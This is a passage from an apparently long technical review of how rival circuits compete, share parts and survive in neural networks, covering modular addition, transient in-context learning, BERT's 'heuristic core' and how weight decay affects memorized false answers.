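Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra circles make a network more robust but use its parameters less efficiently. Results from He and colleagues cast doubt on the claim about efficiency. Their 512-neuron network for addition modulo 23 kept all 11 possible frequencies, and for a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency gave the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Each neuron's output contains errors that depend on its frequency and the position of its wave, and these errors largely cancel when the network adds the outputs of many different neurons.

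The training method also affects how widely a network spreads the same computation across its neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. With the Adam optimizer, the output weights were as concentrated as if about 154 neurons contributed equally. This effective number rose to 254 when the researchers rescaled the gradients to the same size for every neuron. Both methods produced networks that used the same periodic algorithm, and the effective number of neurons varied little between random starts.

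The more spread-out circuits were more robust to random neuron deletion, but their test accuracy was lower, at 97.6% versus 99.8%. The concentrated circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

Networks may also differ in how they combine the two rotations. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock algorithm. They reported a second method, the Pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of a and b on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction from the centre narrows down the sum. For a candidate answer c, with w = 2πk/p as before, the two methods give the logits

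Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in Pizza is a weakness when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the centre and the factor is close to zero, so the right answer barely stands out. Other circles make up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a Pizza network, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

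Which method appeared depended on the architecture. Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a transformer's attention could depend on its input. Networks with little input-dependent attention mostly used Pizza, and those with more mostly used Clock. Wider networks needed more of it before they mostly used Clock. Because the measurements changed gradually near the boundary, the researchers suggest that some networks there run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others, but they did not reverse-engineer one to check. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy had clearly circular embeddings, so many others may use methods that nobody has identified.

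Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They compared 703 trained models and examined two from Zhong and colleagues. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the first-layer neurons for a given frequency responded most strongly when a and b were close together, and their combined activity formed the same filled disc, a pattern thought to be typical of Pizza. If they are right, the pure Clock does not arise in ordinary training, and the description of how Nanda and colleagues' network multiplies its sines and cosines would also have to change.

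The new evidence makes it less likely that Pizza and Clock are entirely separate algorithms, but the networks still behave differently. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that the right answer's logit depends less on the distance between a and b. Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their example Clock network scored 0.85. Networks can differ this much in their outputs even when their activity has the same overall shape. Pizza and Clock may be versions of one method that use attention to different degrees.

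### When sharing makes a pathway faster

The frequencies in modular addition are interchangeable, so small random differences can decide which of them survive. In other tasks, some solutions are faster to learn because of their structure. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) showed this in gated linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add but whose pathways switch on or off depending on the input. The researchers set the switches themselves rather than having the networks learn them.

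Suppose a network must connect any of M kinds of input to any of M kinds of output. It can build a separate pathway for each of the M² combinations, or send them all through a shared middle layer. Both solutions fit the training data. If P combinations pass through the same middle layer, then for equal weights and equal error, that layer learns at a speed proportional to P, and the layers on either side learn at a speed proportional to √P. With ten kinds of input and ten of output, a middle layer shared by all 100 combinations learns 100 times as fast as the middle layer of a separate pathway, and the outer layers learn ten times as fast.

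When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one therefore leaves little gradient for the others. In this case, the faster solution is also the more general one. The analysis includes no weight decay, so a slower but more efficient pathway cannot catch up later, as it does in grokking.

The advantage of sharing depends on how many input-output combinations the training data covers. If training covers only a few outputs for each input, little is shared and the pathways learn at similar speeds. Once training covered about 40% of the combinations, shared pathways reliably dominated, and the networks also handled combinations they had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with altered versions of handwritten digits and small photographs. The starting weights had to be small, because networks that started with large weights learned the trained combinations but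 failed on new ones.

### How far the starting weights decide the winner

These results are related to Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large, randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. Researchers usually find a ticket by training the full network, pruning it and resetting the remaining weights to their initial values. A circle is easier to identify because its mathematical form is known before training, but it is not a subnetwork, since all the circles share the same embedding and neurons.

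Ding and colleagues ran a similar test, training a network that started with only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in a normal run. It learned the task faster than usual and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When the network started with two random frequencies instead, training was harder and at least three circles survived. The winning frequencies' starting values were therefore unusually useful.

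In modular addition, the starting embedding makes some frequencies much more likely to win but rarely determines which ones do, because the other weights and the choice of training examples also matter. The general form of the solution is more predictable than which frequencies it uses. Architecture, weight decay and the optimizer influence how many frequencies remain, how the network combines them and how many neurons it uses.

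It is much less clear whether starting weights determine which circuit wins in language models. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that a number computed from an attention head's weights predicts whether it is an induction head. The correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. But the weights came from fully trained models, so the correlations are not evidence about the heads' starting weights.

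A head's early strength is also not always a reliable guide to its final role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed individual heads through training and found that many first behaved like induction heads, then gradually turned into function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. No head changed in the opposite direction. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four models with different random starts, which suggests that the outcome is more regular than a pure lottery.

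### Redundancy and conflict

A network can keep several circuits without harm if they give the same answer wherever the network is used, or if their errors cancel. The circles in modular addition are an example. Removing one may reduce the margin or accuracy, but the circles do not implement different rules. Circuits conflict when they support different answers to the same input, and removing one can then make the network more accurate.

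Two circuits can give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs. In Saxe and colleagues' task, separate and shared pathways give the same answers on every combination seen in training, but only the shared ones work on new combinations. So if both circuits remain after training, one may cause errors on new inputs even though their outputs match on all the training data.

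In language models, it is hard even to establish that two circuits exist. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that repeated searches for the circuit behind one task gave substantially different results. One method varied only the order in which the search examined attention heads within a layer. The model may contain several adequate circuits, or the search may be unreliable.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence of real differences. It compared circuits for variants of a single task, such as identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. A circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another, and for some pairs it failed in both directions. Such circuits may handle different inputs, in which case they are neither redundant nor in conflict.

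## Are rival circuits separate, or do they share parts?

In the sparse parity networks, mostly different neurons produced the answers before and after generalization, so pruning the earlier ones left the general solution intact. Other rival circuits overlap, such as the circles in modular addition. If two circuits share parts, deleting one can damage the other, but the growth of one may also help the other. The most detailed evidence of sharing comes from in-context learning, which can appear during training and then fade.

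### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images followed by a query image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query. Because every character kept its label throughout training, the network could answer either by finding a matching image in the input and copying its label (in-context learning) or by remembering which label belongs to which character (in-weights learning).

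Singh and colleagues tested for in-context learning by giving familiar characters the labels 0 and 1 at random, so that remembered labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. The decline is surprising because copying the label from the context gives the right answer on every training input.

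A penalty on the squared size of the weights preserved in-context learning throughout training, while in-weights learning faded. Singh and colleagues conclude that the in-context circuit needs a smaller weight norm than the in-weights circuit. This fits the efficiency theory, since a list of 1,600 characters and their labels takes more storage than a copying rule that works for any character. With a much stronger penalty, however, in-context learning still declined.

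They suspected that the two circuits compete for space in the residual stream. Widening it made in-context learning peak higher and fade more slowly. To check whether width simply helps in-context learning directly, they trained other networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning, so reduced interference more likely explains the earlier gain. This evidence is indirect, because they did not identify either circuit.

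### The strategy that takes over

Several of the same researchers studied the network's internal workings in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reduced the transformer to two attention layers with eight heads each. Every input now contained two labelled images and a query, and one of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query. The dataset had 12,800 characters, many of them rotated or mirrored versions of others, with 20 images of each.

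Four tests separated the possible strategies:

| Test | The two labelled images | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The query's character and another, relabelled 0 and 1 | The network copies the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | Two other characters, neither with the query's usual label | The network recalls the label unaided |
| Mixed | Two other characters, one with the query's usual label | The network recalls the label, at least when the label is in the input |
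| Flipped | The query's character and another, with their usual labels swapped | Copying outweighs recall; a score near zero shows the opposite |

For every test except the in-weights one, the researchers considered only the two labels in the input as possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

Copying came first and dominated the network's answers. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both copying and recall were present, and the balance shifted steadily toward recall. By the end, the network scored near zero on the flipped test and 98.7% on the mixed test. But it still failed the in-weights test, getting only 0.08% of the answers right even in a run 16 times as long.

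The winner was therefore a hybrid. The network had stored which label belongs to which character, but it could use these pairings only when the right label appeared somewhere in the input. The researchers call this "context-constrained in-weights learning". Without the mixed test, the hybrid would have been easy to mistake for ordinary memorization.

### One layer stays and the other changes its role

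Copying takes two steps. At each label, a first-layer head attends to the image just before it and adds information about that image to the label's position. A second-layer head then compares the query with the label positions, attends to the one with the matching image, and copies its label to the output. This is the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues described earlier.

In the hybrid, the second-layer heads still compare the query with the label positions and copy the label they attend to. But at each label, the first-layer heads now attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The researchers believe the first-layer heads turn the label into a representation of the character it belongs to, which the query can match directly, but they could not verify this.

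They tested the idea of a shared second layer by combining weights from different points in the same training run. They took the second layer and the output weights from the end of training, when the hybrid dominated, and joined them to the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Except at the very beginning of training, the combined network behaved much as the original had at that checkpoint. In-context learning still rose and fell across the checkpoints, even though the second layer never changed. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint.

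The change of strategy therefore happened in the first layer. At the end of training, the second layer could still support copying, but it no longer received the information that copying needs. This is stronger evidence of reuse than similar attention patterns would be, because the same weights worked in both circuits.

The hybrid also depended on the first layer, even though a transformer with a single attention layer can learn the same strategy. In the two-layer network, removing the first layer's contribution to the information that second-layer heads copy lowered the score on the mixed test from 98.7% to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to what those heads match the query against lowered the score to 57.5%.

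### How a rival can help

Sharing can also explain why in-context learning appears at all if another strategy eventually replaces it. The researchers trained a network on data with new random labels in every input, so only copying could work. The network got stuck on a plateau and learned very slowly, whereas copying had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, where the hybrid also worked. When they gave the stuck network the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data, and kept that layer fixed, it quickly learned to copy.

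That second layer might have contained remnants of earlier in-context learning. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve and took second layers from different stages of that run. Only layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training enabled a new network to learn copying. A developing hybrid can therefore supply a part that copying needs, but only until that part becomes too specialized.

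Switching a network to the ordinary data produced a temporary rise in copying if the network had only begun to learn the hybrid, but copying never emerged if the hybrid was already fully formed.

Experiments contradicted two simpler explanations. In-context learning was not a necessary step toward the hybrid, which developed at roughly its usual pace when the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the preceding image. Copying also didn't depend on particular heads starting out close to a copying circuit by chance. The researchers identified the three first-layer heads responsible for copying in one run. When they repeated the run from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, copying still appeared, only slightly later.

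### Cooperation and competition in one equation

*Strategy Coopetition* condenses these results into a toy model with four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**. Vector **a** stands for the first layer's role in copying and **d** for its role in the hybrid. Vectors **b** and **c** stand for the second layer, which both strategies use. Asterisks mark the target values, so the errors of copying and of the hybrid are

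E_copy = ‖**a**\* ⊗ **b**\* ⊗ **c**\* − **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖²

E_hybrid = ‖**d**\* ⊗ **b**\* ⊗ **c**\* − **d** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. A strategy therefore works only if all three of its vectors fit together. The total loss is

(E_copy + μ) × E_hybrid + α‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖².

The last term represents competition for the first layer. It penalizes the network when **a** and **d** are both large, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Cooperation comes from **b** and **c**, because learning them for one strategy also helps the other.

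If μ were zero, perfecting either strategy would remove the whole loss. With a positive μ, perfect copying still leaves a loss of μ × E_hybrid, so only perfecting the hybrid can remove the loss completely. The pressure to improve the hybrid is proportional to E_copy + μ. The researchers set μ to 0.1, so as E_copy falls from 1 to 0, this sum falls from 1.1 to 0.1, which reduces the pressure to one-eleventh of its initial strength without removing it, much as in gradient starvation.

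To make the hybrid slower to learn, the researchers gave **d** 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each. In the simulation, copying improved first. Then **d** grew, the competition term drove **a** toward zero, and copying failed again. The hybrid also briefly got worse just as copying approached its best performance. The researchers then went back to the transformer's loss curves and found the same small setback.

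The researchers chose μ and α to produce competition and a preference for the hybrid, so the model shows that these two conditions are enough to make copying fade, but not that they exist in the transformer. The model is more useful for making predictions. When μ was set to zero, copying did not fade, which suggested that in-context learning would persist if it could become as accurate as its rival.

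Copying is at a disadvantage on the ordinary data because it usually has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a fixed label. The researchers removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the input identical to the query. They kept all 20 drawings of each character, so remembering the labels was no easier than before. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer network and the larger transformer from the 2023 study, although the comparison is less complete for the larger model because its in-context learning on ordinary data had only partly faded by the end of the run.

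The results may depend on the architecture. When the researchers added layers of neurons and used only five images per character, in-context learning faded and then returned. They restricted their main analysis to attention-only networks partly because such reversals make it hard to say which strategy wins in the end.

### Different networks share different parts

Rival circuits sometimes share a first-layer step instead of diverging there. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a two-layer transformer on Markov chains like those of Park and colleagues. When the model used pairs of neighbouring symbols, inferring a chain's probabilities and recalling them from training both began with first-layer attention to the preceding symbol.

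The methods differed in the second layer. To infer the probabilities, an induction head found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what had followed them. To recall them, the second attention layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a summary that identified the chain. A layer of neurons then turned this summary into a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues moved the summary from one chain's sequence into another's, the network made predictions for the first chain. They did not swap layers between checkpoints, so their results show that the methods share a first step, but not necessarily the same weights.

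Circuits that share a step can still compete. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network began to memorize before an induction head could form. With more, the induction head usually formed first. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of the first-layer attention that the induction head needs, without changing the network's architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. These interventions are good evidence that relative speed decides which circuit forms first near the threshold, even when the circuits share steps.

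In language models, one mechanism may help another form without remaining part of it. Many induction heads turn into function-vector heads, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* speculates that this happens because the simpler job makes the harder one easier to learn. The paper also tested 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by deleting heads of each type. Deleting function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, deleting induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads did about as little harm as deleting random heads.

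These models had reused the heads themselves, but the function-vector mechanism did not seem to depend on the remaining induction heads. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports a similar division of labour in small transformers, where heads first learn the same dominant pattern and later specialize.

Circuits can share individual neurons, although Doshi and colleagues found that networks stored false answers and the rule in largely separate ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% false answers, then kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. Even at 80%, the filtered network got nearly every unseen sum right, while the discarded part mainly reproduced the false answers.

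Deleting whole neurons improved accuracy much less than filtering did, even when Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by periodicity, as Doshi and colleagues had. Combining deletion with filtering was also worse than filtering the full network, so the deleted neurons must have carried part of the rule and part of the noise. This is consistent with the earlier result, because some neurons can carry mostly one or the other while many others carry both.

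The filter does not split the network into two parts that add up to the original, because a neuron's response to two combined signals is not the sum of its responses to each. It also requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves, which is rarely possible outside such simple tasks.

### A direct test in a language model

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) asked whether competition between separate subnetworks could explain how BERT, an early language model with about 125 million parameters, generalizes. They fine-tuned it to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the training data fits a crude rule that if the two sentences share many words, the second follows from the first. The rule fails on "The doctor advised the president", which does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

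BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early in training, but its accuracy on several kinds of trick example rose much later. This resembles grokking, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions based on the sparse parity results. If separate subnetworks compete, the crude rule and the better solution should use different components. The network's effective size (the size of the smallest subnetwork that matches its accuracy) should also fall as the network generalizes.

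They searched for subnetworks by switching off attention heads and whole layers of neurons in the model while keeping its predictions on ordinary examples as close as possible to the full model's. They ran 12 searches that removed half of these components and 12 that removed 70%. The larger subnetworks were all within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples but differed widely on trick examples. On sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Almost all the smaller subnetworks failed on nearly every kind of trick.

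Both predictions were wrong. Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks, including those that did not generalize at all. By chance, the 12 smaller subnetworks would share far fewer than one head on average. The same nine also appeared in subnetworks from just before BERT began to generalize. Effective size stayed about the same on ordinary examples and rose steeply on trick examples.

Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the "heuristic core". Four of them attend mainly from words in one sentence to the same words in the other, as a head that detects shared words would. If the heads only carried out the crude rule, deleting them should have improved accuracy on trick examples. For some of them it did the opposite:

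| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 28.5% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| All three of these | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

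Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT kept the crude solution and added heads that use the core's output to work out more complex relations. To detect that "doctor" and "president" have swapped places, for example, a network first has to match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence.

The ablations support this explanation for the early heads but not for the whole core. Deleting the head in layer 10 improved accuracy on the "if" sentences, and deleting two other late heads had small, mostly positive effects. The name "heuristic" may also be misleading for the three most important heads. Without them, BERT got 96.4% of the swapped sentences wrong, so it still answered as though shared words were enough. Other parts of the network must therefore be able to produce the crude answer, and these heads may mainly provide the word matches needed to correct it.

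The test could also have missed competition between groups of neurons, because the searches never removed a layer of neurons and so every subnetwork contained all of them. Another important difference is that BERT was pretrained, while the sparse parity networks started from random weights. In a second task, recognizing paraphrases, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them were among the nine from the first task. These heads may therefore have matched words before fine-tuning, which would make them convenient to reuse.

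The pattern was similar in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but less clear in GPT-2. Deleting a single shared head from GPT-2 changed its accuracy on the "if" sentences by anywhere from a 12.9-point loss to a 10.2-point gain. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters might generalize differently. Their results rule out a contest between separate sets of attention heads in this BERT model, but not competition between circuits in language models generally.

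### Memorized facts as parts of a general solution

In some tasks the general solution requires memorization. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* studied questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. To answer, a network has to retrieve the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle, then Michelle's birth date. The network in the study learned 40,000 invented facts of this kind, 2,000 of which appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a two-step question.

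The researchers checked whether the intermediate answer, here Michelle, could be decoded from the network's middle layers. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the intermediate answer for questions that used the 2,000 held-out facts. Its final answers to these questions became reliable only after about a million steps.

Another network's training included two-step questions that used each held-out fact, sometimes as the first step and sometimes as the second. Within 300,000 training steps it answered new combinations correctly, and whenever it did, its middle layers contained the intermediate answer. The study concludes that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same reasoning path. According to this account, the path forms early for facts that often appear in combination during training, and the long training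 that follows connects the remaining facts to it.

The decoding supports this conclusion about the steps, but it does not show that the two networks carry them out with the same internal circuit. The study also covers only transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. This matters because a repeated layer can look up the second fact with the same weights it used for the first, whereas an ordinary transformer may store the second fact in a layer that the signal has already passed.

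The path also worked only partly on new facts, so the network had not learned a general ability to combine any two facts it knew. The researchers taught the grokked network 2,000 more facts and then asked it two-step questions about them. It could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately, but when the new fact was needed for the second step, it often found the intermediate answer and then could not answer the full question.

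In modular addition, the network no longer needs the stored sums once it can compute them. But a two-step question doesn't contain the information needed to compute when Michelle was born, so deleting that memory would make the general solution fail too.

### When deleting a shortcut does harm

Reuse makes it harder to improve a network by removing its shortcuts. Someone who checked only BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples might have concluded that the three early heads were dispensable. A safer test would measure both kinds of accuracy before and after the deletion.

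A drop in accuracy still does not prove that the shortcut is a component of the general solution, because a head or neuron may do two unrelated jobs, as many of Liu and Lu's neurons seem to. The weight-swapping experiments are more informative because they show which part can serve both strategies and which part determines the one the network uses. In the character-labelling network, changing the first layer would be a more precise way to restore in-context learning than deleting the second-layer heads that carry out the hybrid, because copying also needs those heads.

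Sharing also limits what weight decay can remove, because the gradient maintains any part that the winning circuit also uses. A strategy can therefore disappear from a network's behaviour while much of its circuit remains. For example, in a network trained on handwritten characters, combining the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from earlier in training restored in-context learning.

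## Does training remove the losing circuit?

A circuit can lose its influence on a network's answers without disappearing. In the character-labelling network, the second layer could still support copying at the end of training, long after the network had stopped copying. The remains of a losing circuit last unless something in the loss still acts against them.

### How weight decay divides the output

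Suppose two circuits produce the same logits on every training example. The cross-entropy depends only on the sum of their contributions, so it is the same whether one circuit supplies the whole sum or each supplies half. Only regularization can favour one split over another, so without it the loss does not favour removing either circuit.

To see which division weight decay favours, let w_G and w_M again be the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits, and fix their total at 1. Let P_G and P_M be the parameter norms the circuits need at full strength. At lower strengths, the norm depends on the number of layers. In a simple ReLU network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so a circuit of strength w needs w^(1/κ) times its full norm. Weight decay penalizes the square of the norm, so the total penalty is proportional to

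w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M².

Suppose the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm, with P_G = 1 and P_M = 2. If κ = 1, the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M². Its minimum is 0.8, at w_G = 0.8 and w_M = 0.2. If the generalizing circuit produced all the output, the penalty would be 1. The less efficient circuit keeps a fifth of the output because the penalty depends on squared strengths, so a small contribution adds very little to it.

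If κ = 2, the penalty is w_G + 4w_M. Moving any output from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing circuit lowers the penalty, so the memorizing circuit ends up producing none of the output.

When κ is above 2, the first bit of strength a circuit gains adds the most penalty. The penalty is still lowest when the generalizing circuit produces all the output, but a network that relies entirely on memorization can get stuck. With κ = 3, that network's penalty is 4. As output moves to the generalizing circuit, the penalty rises to about 4.02 when 1.5% has moved, then falls toward 1. Gradient descent with small steps would not cross this barrier, so either circuit producing all the output can be a stable end point.

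Varma and colleagues proved the general result for any number of circuits. When κ is below 2, the best strength for each circuit is proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

When κ is 2 or more, every circuit less efficient than the best one gets a strength of zero. For a circuit that needs twice the norm of its only rival, this gives:

| κ | Share of the output it keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 11% |
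| 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 or more | 0 |

Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation of grokking, so by this formula the memorizing table should have contributed a ninth of the output. This would not lower test accuracy, because the logit for the right answer would still be eight times as large as the logit for the memorizing table's wrong answer.

The theorem assumes the circuits agree exactly on the training data and share no weights, so their penalties add. It also treats the circuits as fixed except for their strengths. It describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach, as the case of κ = 3 shows.

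It is unclear which value of κ fits real networks. Nearly all have at least two layers of weights, which suggests that κ is at least 2 and the losing circuit should vanish. But when Varma and colleagues continued training their networks on smaller datasets, the ratio of the two circuits' logits changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, without the jump expected for a κ of 2 or more. A value slightly below 2 would fit better. At κ = 1.8 the exponent is −18, so doubling one circuit's relative norm changes the ratio by a factor of about 260,000. Semi-grokking would also require a κ below 2, if it is a lasting balance and not a plateau.

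κ may seem lower than the number of layers because circuits share parts. If two circuits share every layer except the last, strengthening one changes only its last-layer weights. Its output is then proportional to those weights, as when κ = 1, and the losing circuit should keep a share. By this reasoning, overlapping circuits are more likely to coexist than separate ones.

Some networks show all-or-nothing outcomes. In the Markov chain experiments by Gibson and colleagues, networks near the threshold of 94 chains either developed an induction head or memorized, with few cases in between. However, they attribute this to a race between the circuits, so these outcomes provide little evidence about κ.

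### False answers in the training data

A circuit is harder to remove when it fits training examples that the other circuit gets wrong. Doshi and colleagues created this situation by putting false answers into an addition table. Only memorization fits those examples, so the memorizing neurons keep lowering the training loss, and regularization can remove them only if it outweighs that benefit.

Their main network added numbers modulo 97 and had 500 hidden neurons, each of which squared its input. It trained on half of the possible pairs, and 35% of the training answers were random. To separate the two kinds of neuron, Doshi and colleagues broke each neuron's weights down into frequencies and calculated how concentrated they were. If uₖ is the size of frequency k, the score is

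Σ uₖ⁴ / (Σ uₖ²)².

The score equals 1 when the weights contain a single frequency and 1/97 when all frequencies are equally strong. Each neuron's final score was the average of the scores for its first-number, second-number and output weights. Without regularization, the neurons split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The pruning experiments described earlier showed that the high-scoring neurons carried the rule and the low-scoring neurons carried the false answers.

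Doshi and colleagues then varied the regularization, the amount of data and the share of false answers, and sorted the trained networks into phases. With 35% false answers, the boundaries were:

| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | The rule and most false answers |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70–90% | The rule and some false answers |
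| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | The rule only |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | The training answers only |
| Forgetting or confusion | below 90% | below 90% | Neither one reliably |

"Inversion" means the network does better on unseen sums than on its own training data. It happens because the network gives the true sum even for training examples with false answers.

In the main network, a weight decay of 0 led to coexistence, 5 to partial inversion and 15 to full inversion. With regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both training and test data, as in ordinary grokking. Later it stopped giving the false answers, and its training accuracy dropped suddenly to about the share of training answers that were true.

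#### Outvoted or gone?

When a network stops giving false answers, it may have lost them, or it may still store them while the rule outweighs them. Doshi and colleagues' pruning experiments help distinguish these cases. In a partially inverted network, removing the most periodic neurons, which carry out the rule, made the network reproduce more of the false answers. The memorizing neurons had still been storing these answers, but the rule had outweighed them. In a fully inverted network, which had few memorizing neurons left, the same removal recovered hardly any false answers, apart from a small rise toward the end.

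Weight decay had turned most of them into periodic neurons that helped carry out the rule. Dropout had the same effect, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to redundancy. Many neurons in a wide network can share a frequency, so the rule survives when dropout switches some of them off at random, while a stored answer has no such backup.

Even after full inversion, the researchers found two peaks in the logits for individual examples with false answers, one at the true sum and a much lower one at the false answer. Elimination by weight decay is therefore a matter of degree, and a model with zero accuracy on the false answers can still retain a trace of them.

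Stronger weight decay can destroy the winning circuit too. At a decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and ignored the false answers, but then its weights shrank toward zero and it lost the rule. This collapse occurred only with adaptive optimizers and neurons that square their input or respond in a similarly curved way. But in that network, the decay that nearly eliminated the losing circuit was not far below the level that destroyed the winning one.

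### Turning a circuit down

Batch normalization also stopped networks from giving false answers, but it did so by suppressing the memorizing neurons with low scaling factors. Doshi and colleagues compared networks with and without it, this time with 20% false answers, and found about the same mix of periodic and non-periodic neurons in both.

Scaling factors are ordinary trainable parameters, so later training could raise them again and bring the stored answers back. This could not happen with a neuron that weight decay has converted to another use, because it no longer holds a stored answer. Setting all the scaling factors to the same value would directly test how much remains of the stored answers.

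The contrast between the two methods is clear in these small networks but doesn't hold everywhere. The networks with batch normalization also trained on small random batches, and smaller batches favoured the rule even without normalization. In three-layer networks, batch normalization led only to coexistence. Layer normalization, the related method that most transformers use, showed no sign of turning down memorizing neurons. Dropout did little to remove false answers in transformers. Weight decay was the most dependable of these methods, producing full inversion in transformers, three-layer networks and a handwritten-digit classifier.

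#### When the rule is the loser

The suppressed circuit can also be the one that generalizes. Liu and Lu trained networks on sums with 80% false answers, and the networks did badly on unseen sums until filtering brought out the rule.

Another of their tests did not require knowing the rule's frequencies. After training, they replaced the ReLU in every neuron with either a squaring function or the mirror image of ReLU, without retraining the network. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the false answers fell. Unlike the rule, the stored answers evidently depended on the exact shape of each neuron's response.

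The rule was still present after these networks had trained with weight decay, typically for 200,000 epochs. This makes sense because the rule still gave the correct answer on the remaining true examples, so the gradient kept maintaining it. A circuit can therefore lose control of most of the output and still survive if it is useful enough on part of the data.

#### Overriding the rule one example at a time

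In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a more selective kind of suppression. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers. The network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the true first digit for nearly all the sums with false answers, although it had never seen their true answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the false answers, and eventually reproduced nearly all of them while still adding unseen numbers correctly.

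Du and colleagues tested whether the network skipped addition on the examples it had memorized, or added as usual and then overrode the result. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activity into an answer as if that layer were the last. On the memorized examples, layer 2 gave the true first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. By layer 3, these figures were about 0% and 100%, so the network had computed much of the correct answer and then replaced it.

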